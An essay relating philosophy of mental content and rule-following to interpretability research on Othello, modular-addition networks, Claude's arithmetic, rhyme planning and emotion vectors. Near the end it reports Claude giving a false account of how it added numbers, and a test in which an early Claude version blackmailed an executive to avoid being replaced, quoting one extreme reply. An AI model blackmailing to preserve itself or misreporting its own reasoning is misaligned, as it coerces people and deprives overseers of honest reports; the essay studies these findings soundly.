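Fred Dretske started from the way smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is true is 1. Information in this sense can't be false. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that Dretske accounted for error by holding that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the subject was learning to use it. If Anna learned to use a state by looking at horses in daylight, the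 state means "horse", and she is mistaken when a dark cow later produces it. Critics reply that a dark cow would also have produced the state during the learning period if she had seen one, so even then the state carried only the information "horse or dark cow".

The learning period of the Othello network has a clear end, since at some point the researchers stopped training it. But its patterns probably never met Dretske's standard, because even the best probe made some mistakes. One can relax the standard by measuring information in degrees, as the engineer Claude Shannon did:

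*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

*H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about a property *Z*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations *h*. If a disc is equally likely to be mine or yours, we start with one bit of uncertainty. A pattern that is always right removes all of it, and one that is right 99% of the time removes about 0.92 bits. This version allows exceptions, but it brings back the disjunction problem. A pattern that also occurs for your discs in certain confusing positions carries more information about "mine, or yours in a confusing position" than about "mine".

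If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, the network would represent both ownership and colour, along with a great deal else, since a powerful enough probe can extract almost anything that follows from the moves. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, compares this to a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of somebody who doesn't. By combining the brain's responses to various letters, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, though the person doesn't know which words are verbs. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the same worry about Othello, where a probe might recover the list of moves and compute the board itself. The probes did badly on the untrained network even though its activations also contain traces of the moves, which is some evidence against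 that possibility.

### Causes that depend on other causes

Jerry Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem is based on how a state's causes depend on one another. He first published it in *Psychosemantics* in 1987 and refined it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. On his theory, Anna's state means "horse" if horses cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because horses do. Dark cows cause it because they look like horses in poor light. If horses stopped causing it, dark cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if Anna bought a torch and dark cows no longer did. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. The state is an error when a dependent cause, such as a dark cow, produces it.

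Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate late in the game, so the "mine" pattern presumably sometimes occurs for a disc that belongs to the opponent. To apply Fodor's test, researchers could retrain the network until these mistakes disappeared and check that the correct cases remained, then try to remove the correct cases and see whether the mistakes disappeared too. But retraining changes many things at once, and the result might depend on how they retrained it. Anna's case has a similar problem, since horses could stop causing her state in many ways, and in some of them dark cows might still cause it.

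The theory also makes it hard to say how far back along a chain of causes a state's content lies. Horses affect Anna's brain only through the light that reaches her eyes, and the distality problem is to explain why her state is about horses rather than patterns of light. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, argue that a theory of content must solve both problems together, and call doing so the hard problem for theories that rely only on causes and probabilities.

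In the Othello case, it is not even clear what the more distant cause would be. A program generated the 20 million games, so there were no physical discs or board. The probes recovered a position in the game, which follows from the moves and the rules. Saying that the network represents the board is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that a person looking at a board represents it.

### Function and history

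Ruth Millikan explains what a state is about by what it is for. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that produces a sign from the one that uses it. The slap means danger because diving in response to slaps helped beavers survive when there really was danger, which explains why beavers still slap and dive. A slap triggered by a falling branch is an error. Most slaps could even be false alarms, as long as the true ones explain why the practice survived. This gives her an answer to the disjunction problem, because diving in response to falling branches never helped any beaver.

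Networks have no ancestors in the ordinary sense, but many philosophers think that learning can play the same role as natural selection. Nicholas Shea counts both among the processes that stabilise useful behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models qualifies too. In the Othello network, the earlier layers produce the "mine" pattern and the later layers use it to predict legal moves. Training favoured weights that improved these predictions. Whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs around it, so using the pattern helped when the disc really was mine. On this theory, the pattern therefore means "mine", and the network makes an error if it produces the pattern for your disc.

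This theory rules out colour as what the state is about. Once ownership is settled, knowing which player has the black discs doesn't help to predict a legal move, so training didn't select for the use of colour. The theory is less helpful when two descriptions always apply together. "Mine" and "the same colour as the disc about to be played" explain the network's success equally well, and no history of selection could favour one over the other.

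Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the thirtieth move, the network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. They suspect that it sometimes takes shortcuts, using simpler cues such as whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. A wrong "mine" pattern might then be an error, or its accuracy might no longer matter for finding legal moves. Function is even harder to determine in language models, because developers first train them to predict text and then tune them for other purposes, and it is unclear which stage determines what a pattern is for.

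### Role among other states

A fourth approach, conceptual or causal role semantics, identifies a state's content with the role the state plays in the whole system. For example, a mental symbol means "and" if a person moves from two claims to the claim that joins them with this symbol, and back again. This approach has trouble explaining error, because if the role of Anna's state includes everything that causes it, then dark cows are part of that role. Defenders usually count only the role the state plays under normal conditions or in good reasoning, but then they have to explain "normal" or "good" in naturalistic terms. Some borrow the explanation from theories of function.

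Interpretability researchers are well placed to describe such roles. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found a pattern for discs that the latest move had flipped, and reversing it changed the predicted moves. These mechanisms are all organised by ownership, which is a good reason to describe the pattern as "mine".

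But defining content by role can create too many distinctions. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from human championships. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered to a prediction were mostly the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting good moves. If a pattern's entire role determines its content, then "mine" has a different content in each network, although both networks keep track of the same thing.

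### Testing for representation by intervention

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow (information, use and possible misrepresentation) into experiments, without trying to choose between the theories above. Philosophers widely accept these conditions, and Harding treats them as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

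A probe is enough to test whether activations carry information about a property. They do if the probe reads the property correctly on new examples. Testing the other two conditions requires interventions. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural moves both probabilities to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" and "were" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else.

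The test for misrepresentation starts with a mistake by the model. In Harding's example, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports the suspicion.

In both tests, the intervention must leave information about other properties roughly as it was. It must also work for every probe that might plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activations, because nobody knows exactly how they do it. The result therefore depends on which probes seem plausible. If only linear probes seem plausible, no probe for colour succeeds in the Othello network, so the test for whether the network uses colour cannot be applied.

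Small Othello networks show why carrying information about something is not enough to make an internal state about it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, but interventions indicated that it was not using this information to choose moves, though a four-layer network did use it.

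There is strong evidence that the original network uses these patterns. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The same directions worked on both players' turns, whereas a direction for "black" would have had to reverse each turn. This favours describing the patterns in terms of ownership rather than colour.

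These experiments made the network treat a disc as something it was not, so they show that the patterns can misrepresent the position. They did not correct mistakes the network made on its own. Harding's test would require finding a position late in the game where the network predicts an illegal move, correcting the pattern for the misread square and checking whether the network still predicts that move.

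On a given turn, no intervention could change who owns a disc without also changing its colour. Harding accepts that when researchers cannot separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Nanda and colleagues add that a property that seems natural to a person may not be natural for a model. They imagine a physics model with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call the neuron a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

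*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task. The paper also drops her condition about misrepresentation, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains a success or failure by itself. Harding stipulates the task deliberately so that she can test which properties of a text a model represents without first deciding whether the model's states are about anything beyond the text.

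### Twin Earth and the training data

In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that what is inside a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's words refer to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, which looks and tastes like H₂O but is a different substance. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been alike in every internal respect that matters here. Putnam maintained that when they said "water", the man on Earth referred to H₂O and his double to XYZ.

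Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts in 1979, varying the thinker's community instead of the chemistry of his surroundings. In his example, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. According to Burge, the man in this community has no belief about arthritis, and the belief he does have could be true. The view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker is called externalism.

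The argument applies easily to networks, because two networks can be exactly alike. Suppose engineers train one language model on everything written on Earth up to 1750 and another on everything written on Twin Earth up to 1750. The texts match letter for letter, so if training starts from the same random numbers and runs the same way, the finished weights are identical. Every probe, attribution graph and intervention will give the same result on both models. If Putnam and Burge are right, and if the models' states are about anything beyond text, a feature for "water" could be about H₂O in one model and XYZ in the other.

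The same goes for the Othello network. Suppose a country had 64 villages, each loyal to one of two lords or to neither, and villages changed sides by the rules of Othello. A record of which village each lord captured would be indistinguishable from a record of the game. Training on it could produce the same weights, and nothing inside the network would show whether "mine" was about discs or villages.

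Theories based on function make content depend on history as well. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact replica of him. If content requires a history of selection or learning, the replica has no thoughts at first, and a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would have no content either. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and count it against such theories.

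Some philosophers reject externalism about the content that explains behaviour, holding that Putnam's two men act alike because they share a "narrow" content. This seems reasonable for predicting a network's outputs, since identical networks give identical outputs to identical prompts. But narrow content does not settle whether what a state represents is true. "Water is H₂O" is true when the man on Earth says it and false when his double does, so even a probe for truth relies on some connection between the model and its surroundings.

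For real language models, philosophers have proposed several accounts of that connection. Harding mentions that some count causal roles that extend beyond the model, some think a model's outputs refer to things because the model belongs to a linguistic community, and others think tuning can give it tasks that involve the world. On these accounts, researchers would look at the training data, the tuning process and the people whose language the model uses. This is an ordinary kind of evidence, though it may be hard to get, particularly when a company keeps its training data secret.

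If externalism is right, inspecting a network's weights and activations could never fully determine what its states are about, however good the tools became. Content could still be part of the natural world. Davidson compared the case to sunburn. A burn from the sun and a burn from a lamp may be physically identical, but only the first is sunburn. Science can still explain sunburn, and a doctor can find out which burn a patient has by asking where the patient has been. To object to naturalism on these grounds, one would have to argue that content remains undetermined even after we add every fact about the network's training, surroundings and use.

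## Does complete reverse-engineering settle which rule a network follows?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work to raise a more general doubt than Putnam's or Burge's. He asked what makes it true that somebody means addition by "+", and found nothing in the person's mind or behaviour that does. Small neural networks that add are a good test of this argument because researchers have reverse-engineered them in unusual detail and can list every answer they give.

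### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, "quus". Sider's teaching handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines the quus of two numbers as their sum if both are less than 57, and as 5 otherwise. Every sum Jones had done before fits quus as well as plus. If she has always meant quus, she should have answered 5.

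Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The sceptic lets her use any fact about her mind and behaviour. She might reply that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has counted only a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that gives a different result for heaps larger than any of those.

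A more promising reply is that Jones meant plus because she would have answered 125 if asked earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections that Kripke makes to this reply. Jones's dispositions are finite, because most numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so the sceptic can redefine quus to depart from plus only for those numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and 28 is correct if he means whatever function he is disposed to compute. Finally, Jones's dispositions determine only what she will answer, not what she ought to answer given what she means by "+".

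Simon Blackburn answered the objection about finiteness by comparing Jones to a glass, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although no glass will ever get there. Jones might likewise be disposed to give the sum for numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could arrive on Alpha Centauri unchanged, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. We could learn little about her dispositions now from what she would say with such a brain.

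Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything insane and intolerable. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that we can still properly talk about meaning even though no fact about a speaker fixes what they mean.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 68 + 57 gives 12 instead of 125. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and it produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions.

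The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, much as the hour hand of a clock does:

1. It represents each number by an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two angles *A* and *B* using the formula cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* × cos *B* − sin *A* × sin *B*, and a similar one for the sine.
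3. It compares the combined angle with the angle *C* of each possible answer by computing cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is 1 when the angles match and less otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 68 + 57 at frequency 14. Since 14 × 68 = 952, which is eight times 113 with 48 left over, the angle for 68 is eight full turns and 48/113 of another. Full turns make no difference, so this is 152.9°. In the same way, 14 × 57 leaves 7, and the angle for 57 is 22.3°. The cosines are −0.8904 and 0.9252, and the sines are 0.4552 and 0.3795. The formula gives

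(−0.8904 × 0.9252) − (0.4552 × 0.3795) = −0.9965

This is the cosine of 175.2°, which is 55/113 of a turn. The angle for 12 is the same, because 14 × 12 = 168, which leaves a remainder of 55 when divided by 113.

One frequency is not enough in practice. At frequency 14, moving eight numbers along takes us 112/113 of the way round the circle, almost back to where we started, so the wrong answers 4 and 20 score 0.998. The other frequencies separate them from 12. The following table gives the scores for four possible answers, counting all five frequencies equally, although the real network gives some more weight than others:

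| Frequency | Answer 12 | Answer 13 | Answer 5 | Answer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.97 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.80 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | 0.18 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak together at 12, while at any other answer some of them partly cancel the rest. The answers 28 and 109 have the next highest scores, and all the others score below 2.6. The answer under quus, 5, scores below zero.

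Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. They found the same repeating waves throughout the network, from the stored numbers to the final scores. The step from the neurons to the scores matched ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, to within 0.55%. A formula with only the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

The researchers also altered parts of the network's computation and measured the effect on the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything else reduced it by 70%, so what the account left out was mostly noise. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the network's accuracy.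 But when the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

### No room for quus

The network accepts no number above 112, so a computer can quickly run it on all 12,769 possible questions and leave no case untested. Kripke's objection that dispositions are finite therefore does not apply here, and we do not need to ask what the network would do if it were larger. For the same reason, the network cannot be a counterexample to Boghossian, who argues from Kripke's objection that facts about meaning, if they are determinate, do not depend on any more basic facts. His argument is about people, whose "+" covers infinitely many numbers.

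Early in training, the same network behaved rather like somebody who means quus. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest. Its answers to the training questions fitted both addition and a function that differs from addition everywhere else. It became nearly perfect on new questions only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement "grokking".

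Looking inside the network revealed the change much earlier. From about the 1,400th pass, removing the five frequencies made its answers to the training questions increasingly worse as training went on, although with the frequencies in place its performance on both old and new questions hardly changed. It still gave the same right answers, but increasingly by adding and less by memory. From about the 9,400th pass, it lost what it had memorised, and its performance on new questions jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later account in which a circuit that memorises competes with one that generalises. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising.

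David Lewis thought that something like this distinction answers Kripke's sceptic. Someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas someone who follows quus does something different, and nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do that. Boghossian doubts that any suitable notion of "the same way" covers mathematical functions. Another objection is that Jones knows what she means without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. Both objections are weak when applied to the network, because researchers can look for a part of it that treats numbers from 57 upwards differently, and nobody expects the network to know what it means.

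But we still cannot tell from a complete list of answers what the symbols stand for. Suppose that "1" stood for 4, "2" for 4 × 4 = 16, "3" for 64, and so on through the powers of 4, with multiples of 227 subtracted. Then "4" would stand for 256 − 227 = 29, and the network's answer "4" to "1 + 3" would be a correct multiplication, 4 × 64 = 29 modulo 227. Every other correct answer would also be a correct multiplication, because multiplying powers means adding exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this relation to analyse a transformer that has learned to multiply modulo a prime number. As with the Othello villages, we could not tell from anything inside the network which of the two readings is right.

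### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the method described above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, the network used another method, called the pizza.

An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza method works. To add 1 and 3, draw a straight line between them and find its midpoint. It lies in the direction of 2, and doubling 2 gives the answer, 4. For 7 and 9, the midpoint lies towards 8, and twice 8 is 16, which is also 4 on a clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and so fall in two opposite slices of the clock, like slices of a pizza. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always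 the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the answers should be 8 and 10.

Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza network made up for this weakness by using several circles at once. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three. They could also tell the methods apart by the scores. In the pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

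The question of which rule a network follows can mean two things. If a rule is a function that assigns an answer to every question, a perfect clock network and a perfect pizza network follow the same rule, and listing their answers is enough to show this. If a rule is a procedure, they follow different rules, which researchers discovered by examining more than the answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a single network can even contain both procedures.

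Even these networks were less completely understood than they seemed. Nanda and colleagues described what entered the MLP and what came out, but not how its neurons together turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied the missing step for pizza networks modulo 59, though not for the clock network that adds modulo 113. They showed that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, each contributing the area of one rectangle. The exact area, given by a formula from calculus, is the wave the network needs for its scores. The neurons' estimate is off by only 3% to 5%.

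Yip and colleagues also found that, overall, the scores of their main pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Most of its neurons carried a weaker second wave at twice the main frequency, which helped with the opposite numbers that the pizza method handles badly. The label "pizza" correctly described the main mechanism but left out a part that affected the scores.

When there are too many questions to check one by one, a proof could take the place of checking. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes how to turn an explanation of a network into a proof that it gets at least a certain share of answers right, using the task of finding the largest of several numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that a better explanation should allow a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee. The guarantees are still loose. Without trying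 every question, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error in the neurons' estimate stays below a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. More importantly for Kripke's argument, such a proof compares a network with a function that the researchers chose beforehand. Even a proof that the network nearly always gives the sum can't show that the sum is what the network ought to give.

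Researchers have since found similar mechanisms in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same use of waves in a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, and confirms by changing the weights that the network's accuracy depends on these waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from the cosine formula in a network that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock*, work published in 2025 unified all the known methods of addition under an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others. If that is right, the clock and the pizza are two versions of the same, more abstract procedure.

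### What makes a wrong answer an error?

Suppose a hardware fault alters the weights of the network that adds modulo 113, and it now answers 5 to 68 + 57 instead of 12. Researchers could trace exactly how the altered weights led to 5. We could say that the network is adding and has made a mistake, or that it is correctly computing a function that equals addition except in this one case. Both descriptions fit all 12,769 answers and every step of the mechanism.

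Kripke made this point about machines in a 1984 lecture. Burgess (2016) explains in *Kripke on Functionalism* that, for Kripke, a machine malfunctions if it does something other than what it should be doing. On this view, malfunctioning is not a physical property of the machine, because the same event can be a malfunction if we take the machine to be running one program but not if we take it to be running another. We seldom notice this with a calculator because we know its designers wanted it to add. If the calculator had fallen from the sky, we could not tell from its physical workings which program to measure it against.

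The transformer also has designers, who wanted it to add modulo 113, and by that standard 5 is an error. But they chose only the task, while training produced the method. Their intentions therefore set a standard for the network's answers but not for the steps it takes to reach them, and a network that used the pizza method would not be malfunctioning. We can rely on the designers' intentions if we only want to know whether the network has made an error. Doing so is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain meaning without presupposing it, because Kripke can ask what makes it true that the designers meant addition. As Burgess notes, we can't answer that by citing the intentions of a designer of the human brain.

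Training penalises the network for wrong answers, but this does not give us a standard of correctness independent of anybody's intentions. The penalty applied to only about 3,800 questions. If 68 + 57 was not among them, nothing in training counted 5 as wrong, and the training answers fit countless functions that differ from addition elsewhere. Appealing to the rule that produced those answers takes us back to what the designers wanted. And if somebody had mistyped one of the answers as 5, training would have penalised the network for giving the correct sum. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks learned the general method only when training also discouraged large weights or limited the network in some similar way. This helps to explain why the network came to add, but smaller weights do not make an answer correct.

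Theories that base content on function do better. On such a theory, training kept the circuit because adding the angles gave the right answers, so the circuit's function is to add. Training used only some of the questions, but the circuit works the same way on all of them. When a fault stops it from working that way, we can call the result an error without mentioning anybody's intentions.

Appealing to function is harder when a mistake comes from the mechanism itself. Suppose that a pizza network gives the wrong answer for two nearly opposite numbers that never came up in training. The mechanism is working just as it did when training favoured it. We could say that the network is for adding and fails here, or that it is for finding halfway points and succeeds. Its training supports both descriptions, because it added by finding halfway points. So appealing to function can distinguish a breakdown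 from normal working, but it does not always determine which mathematical function the network computes when it works normally.

Kripke would still object that none of this tells us what the network *ought* to answer. He thought that a person who means addition has something like an obligation to answer accordingly. Many philosophers disagree and hold that a theory of meaning only needs to sort answers into correct and incorrect. This weaker requirement seems sufficient for a network, since nobody supposes that a transformer has obligations. It is also much weaker than Davidson's requirement that a believer's attitudes form a rational pattern.

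### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku accepts numbers of many lengths, so nobody could list all its answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it worked out 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the total, combining features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together, the two paths favoured 95.

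When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They had found no such steps in its attribution graph. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating what people write, but had to find its own way of getting the right number.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models can discover principles that connect many facts, but that their reliance on parallel mechanisms makes their understanding radically different from ours. The difference may be smaller for arithmetic. A person who does sums quickly may also estimate the total and work out the last digit separately, and may be unable to describe this accurately afterwards.

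In Kripke's story, Jones could not answer the sceptic by describing her method, because the sceptic could reinterpret the description. Claude's description has the same problem, and it is also false. We should not rely on a model's description of which procedure it used, but Claude's mistake about its procedure is no reason to deny that it was adding, since the school method it described and the two paths it used give the same sum. If Claude had answered 94, we would have called that an error without examining its internals, because the people who wrote its training text and those who asked the question use "+" for addition.

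## What have researchers found inside models that seem to plan, conceal or act under pressure?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, so researchers cannot rely on a model's own explanation of its behaviour. They can instead intervene on an internal state to test whether it influences the behaviour. Researchers choose the name of that state, such as "planned word" or "desperation", and the experiment can show an influence even if the name describes the state poorly.

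### How a line came to end on "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the last word of the couplet about the carrot back to the "it" that ends the first line. Features active at "it" activated features for the sound a rhyme would need, which in turn activated features for two words with that sound, "rabbit" and "habit". Other features favoured an "ab" sound, as in "grab". At the end of the second line, the features for these candidate words contributed to features that made the model say "rabbit".

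The researchers settled their labels for these features before intervening on the original model, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts, when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model switched to the other candidate, "habit", and ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "a starving rabbit".

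A state at the line break therefore influences the last word. But somebody who plans a line also chooses the earlier words to lead up to the ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of a later word, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The change from "starving" to "powerful" is a small piece of evidence for backward planning, since hunger suits a rabbit better than a habit.

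*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests for both stages in models of several sizes. At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers multiplied the activations of the features for its original rhyme by −3. They also took the features for a different rhyme from another couplet and multiplied those activations by 7. This steering tended to make larger models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, produce the new rhyme. The researchers then kept the words a model had written under steering, turned the steering off and let the model supply the ending. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

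If the steered words had strongly prepared for the new rhyme, the original rhyme should have been harder to fit in. The result suggests that these words often allowed either rhyme, so the evidence is weaker for backward planning than for forward planning. The test is severe, though, because the first line, which set up the original rhyme, was still there.

*What's the plan?* reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, including some much smaller than those in which steering changed the rhyme. The papers may disagree partly because they count different things as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two standards. The weaker one requires that a probe can read the coming rhyme much better from the activations at one position than from those at other positions. The stricter one requires that replacing the activations at that position with those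 from a poem with another rhyme redirects the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* goes further and requires the early representation to influence every word that leads up to the planned one. A model could easily meet the first standard and fail the other two, much as the one-layer Othello network represented the board in its activations but did not use that representation to choose moves.

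Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the poems in which they found no features for planned words. Their tool, a transcoder, may have lacked such features, or the model may not always plan. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the missing features alone.

Even the strictest definition of a plan does not distinguish aiming at an ending from predicting it. We can reasonably call the pattern a plan in this sense, but whether it is an intention depends on what intentions are.

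### Finding patterns for emotions

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger model, sometimes writes as if it were delighted, worried or frustrated. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal states behind this behaviour. They used 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, leaving out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet. From each of these averages, they then subtracted the average across all the emotions.

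Suppose a layer had three neurons whose average activations were (4, 1, 2) for stories about desperation and (3, 1, 0) for all the stories. The "desperate" vector would be the difference, (1, 0, 2). To steer the model towards desperation, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations, so that (2, 2, 2) might become (3, 2, 4). In the real study, the researchers also removed from each vector the main patterns that varied in emotionally neutral text, because these could make a vector respond to something other than emotion.

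The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The prompts differed only in the dose. When it rose from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The user expressed no fear in either prompt, and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the increase reflected the model's assessment of the situation.

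They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. From its choices they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

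The researchers then added vectors while the model read about certain activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the Elo scale used in chess, this would give it a 77% chance of being chosen over an activity that had previously had the same score. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce the chance to about 15%. Across 35 vectors, those that had correlated most strongly with the model's preferences also changed those preferences most when added (a correlation of 0.85).

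This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices, but it doesn't show that the model likes anything. If adding the "hostile" vector makes the model reject a task, the model may have come to dislike the task or may have read it as more hostile. Each vector was also large, at half the usual size of the activations the researchers added it to, so the experiment is better evidence that the state can affect choices than of how much it affects them in an ordinary conversation.

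### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, describes tests in which the researchers steered the model in harder situations. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

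Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model reasoned about how little time it had left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. Adding the vector made blackmail more frequent. Adding the "calm" vector made it less frequent, so the increase under "desperate" was not simply the effect of disturbing the model. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

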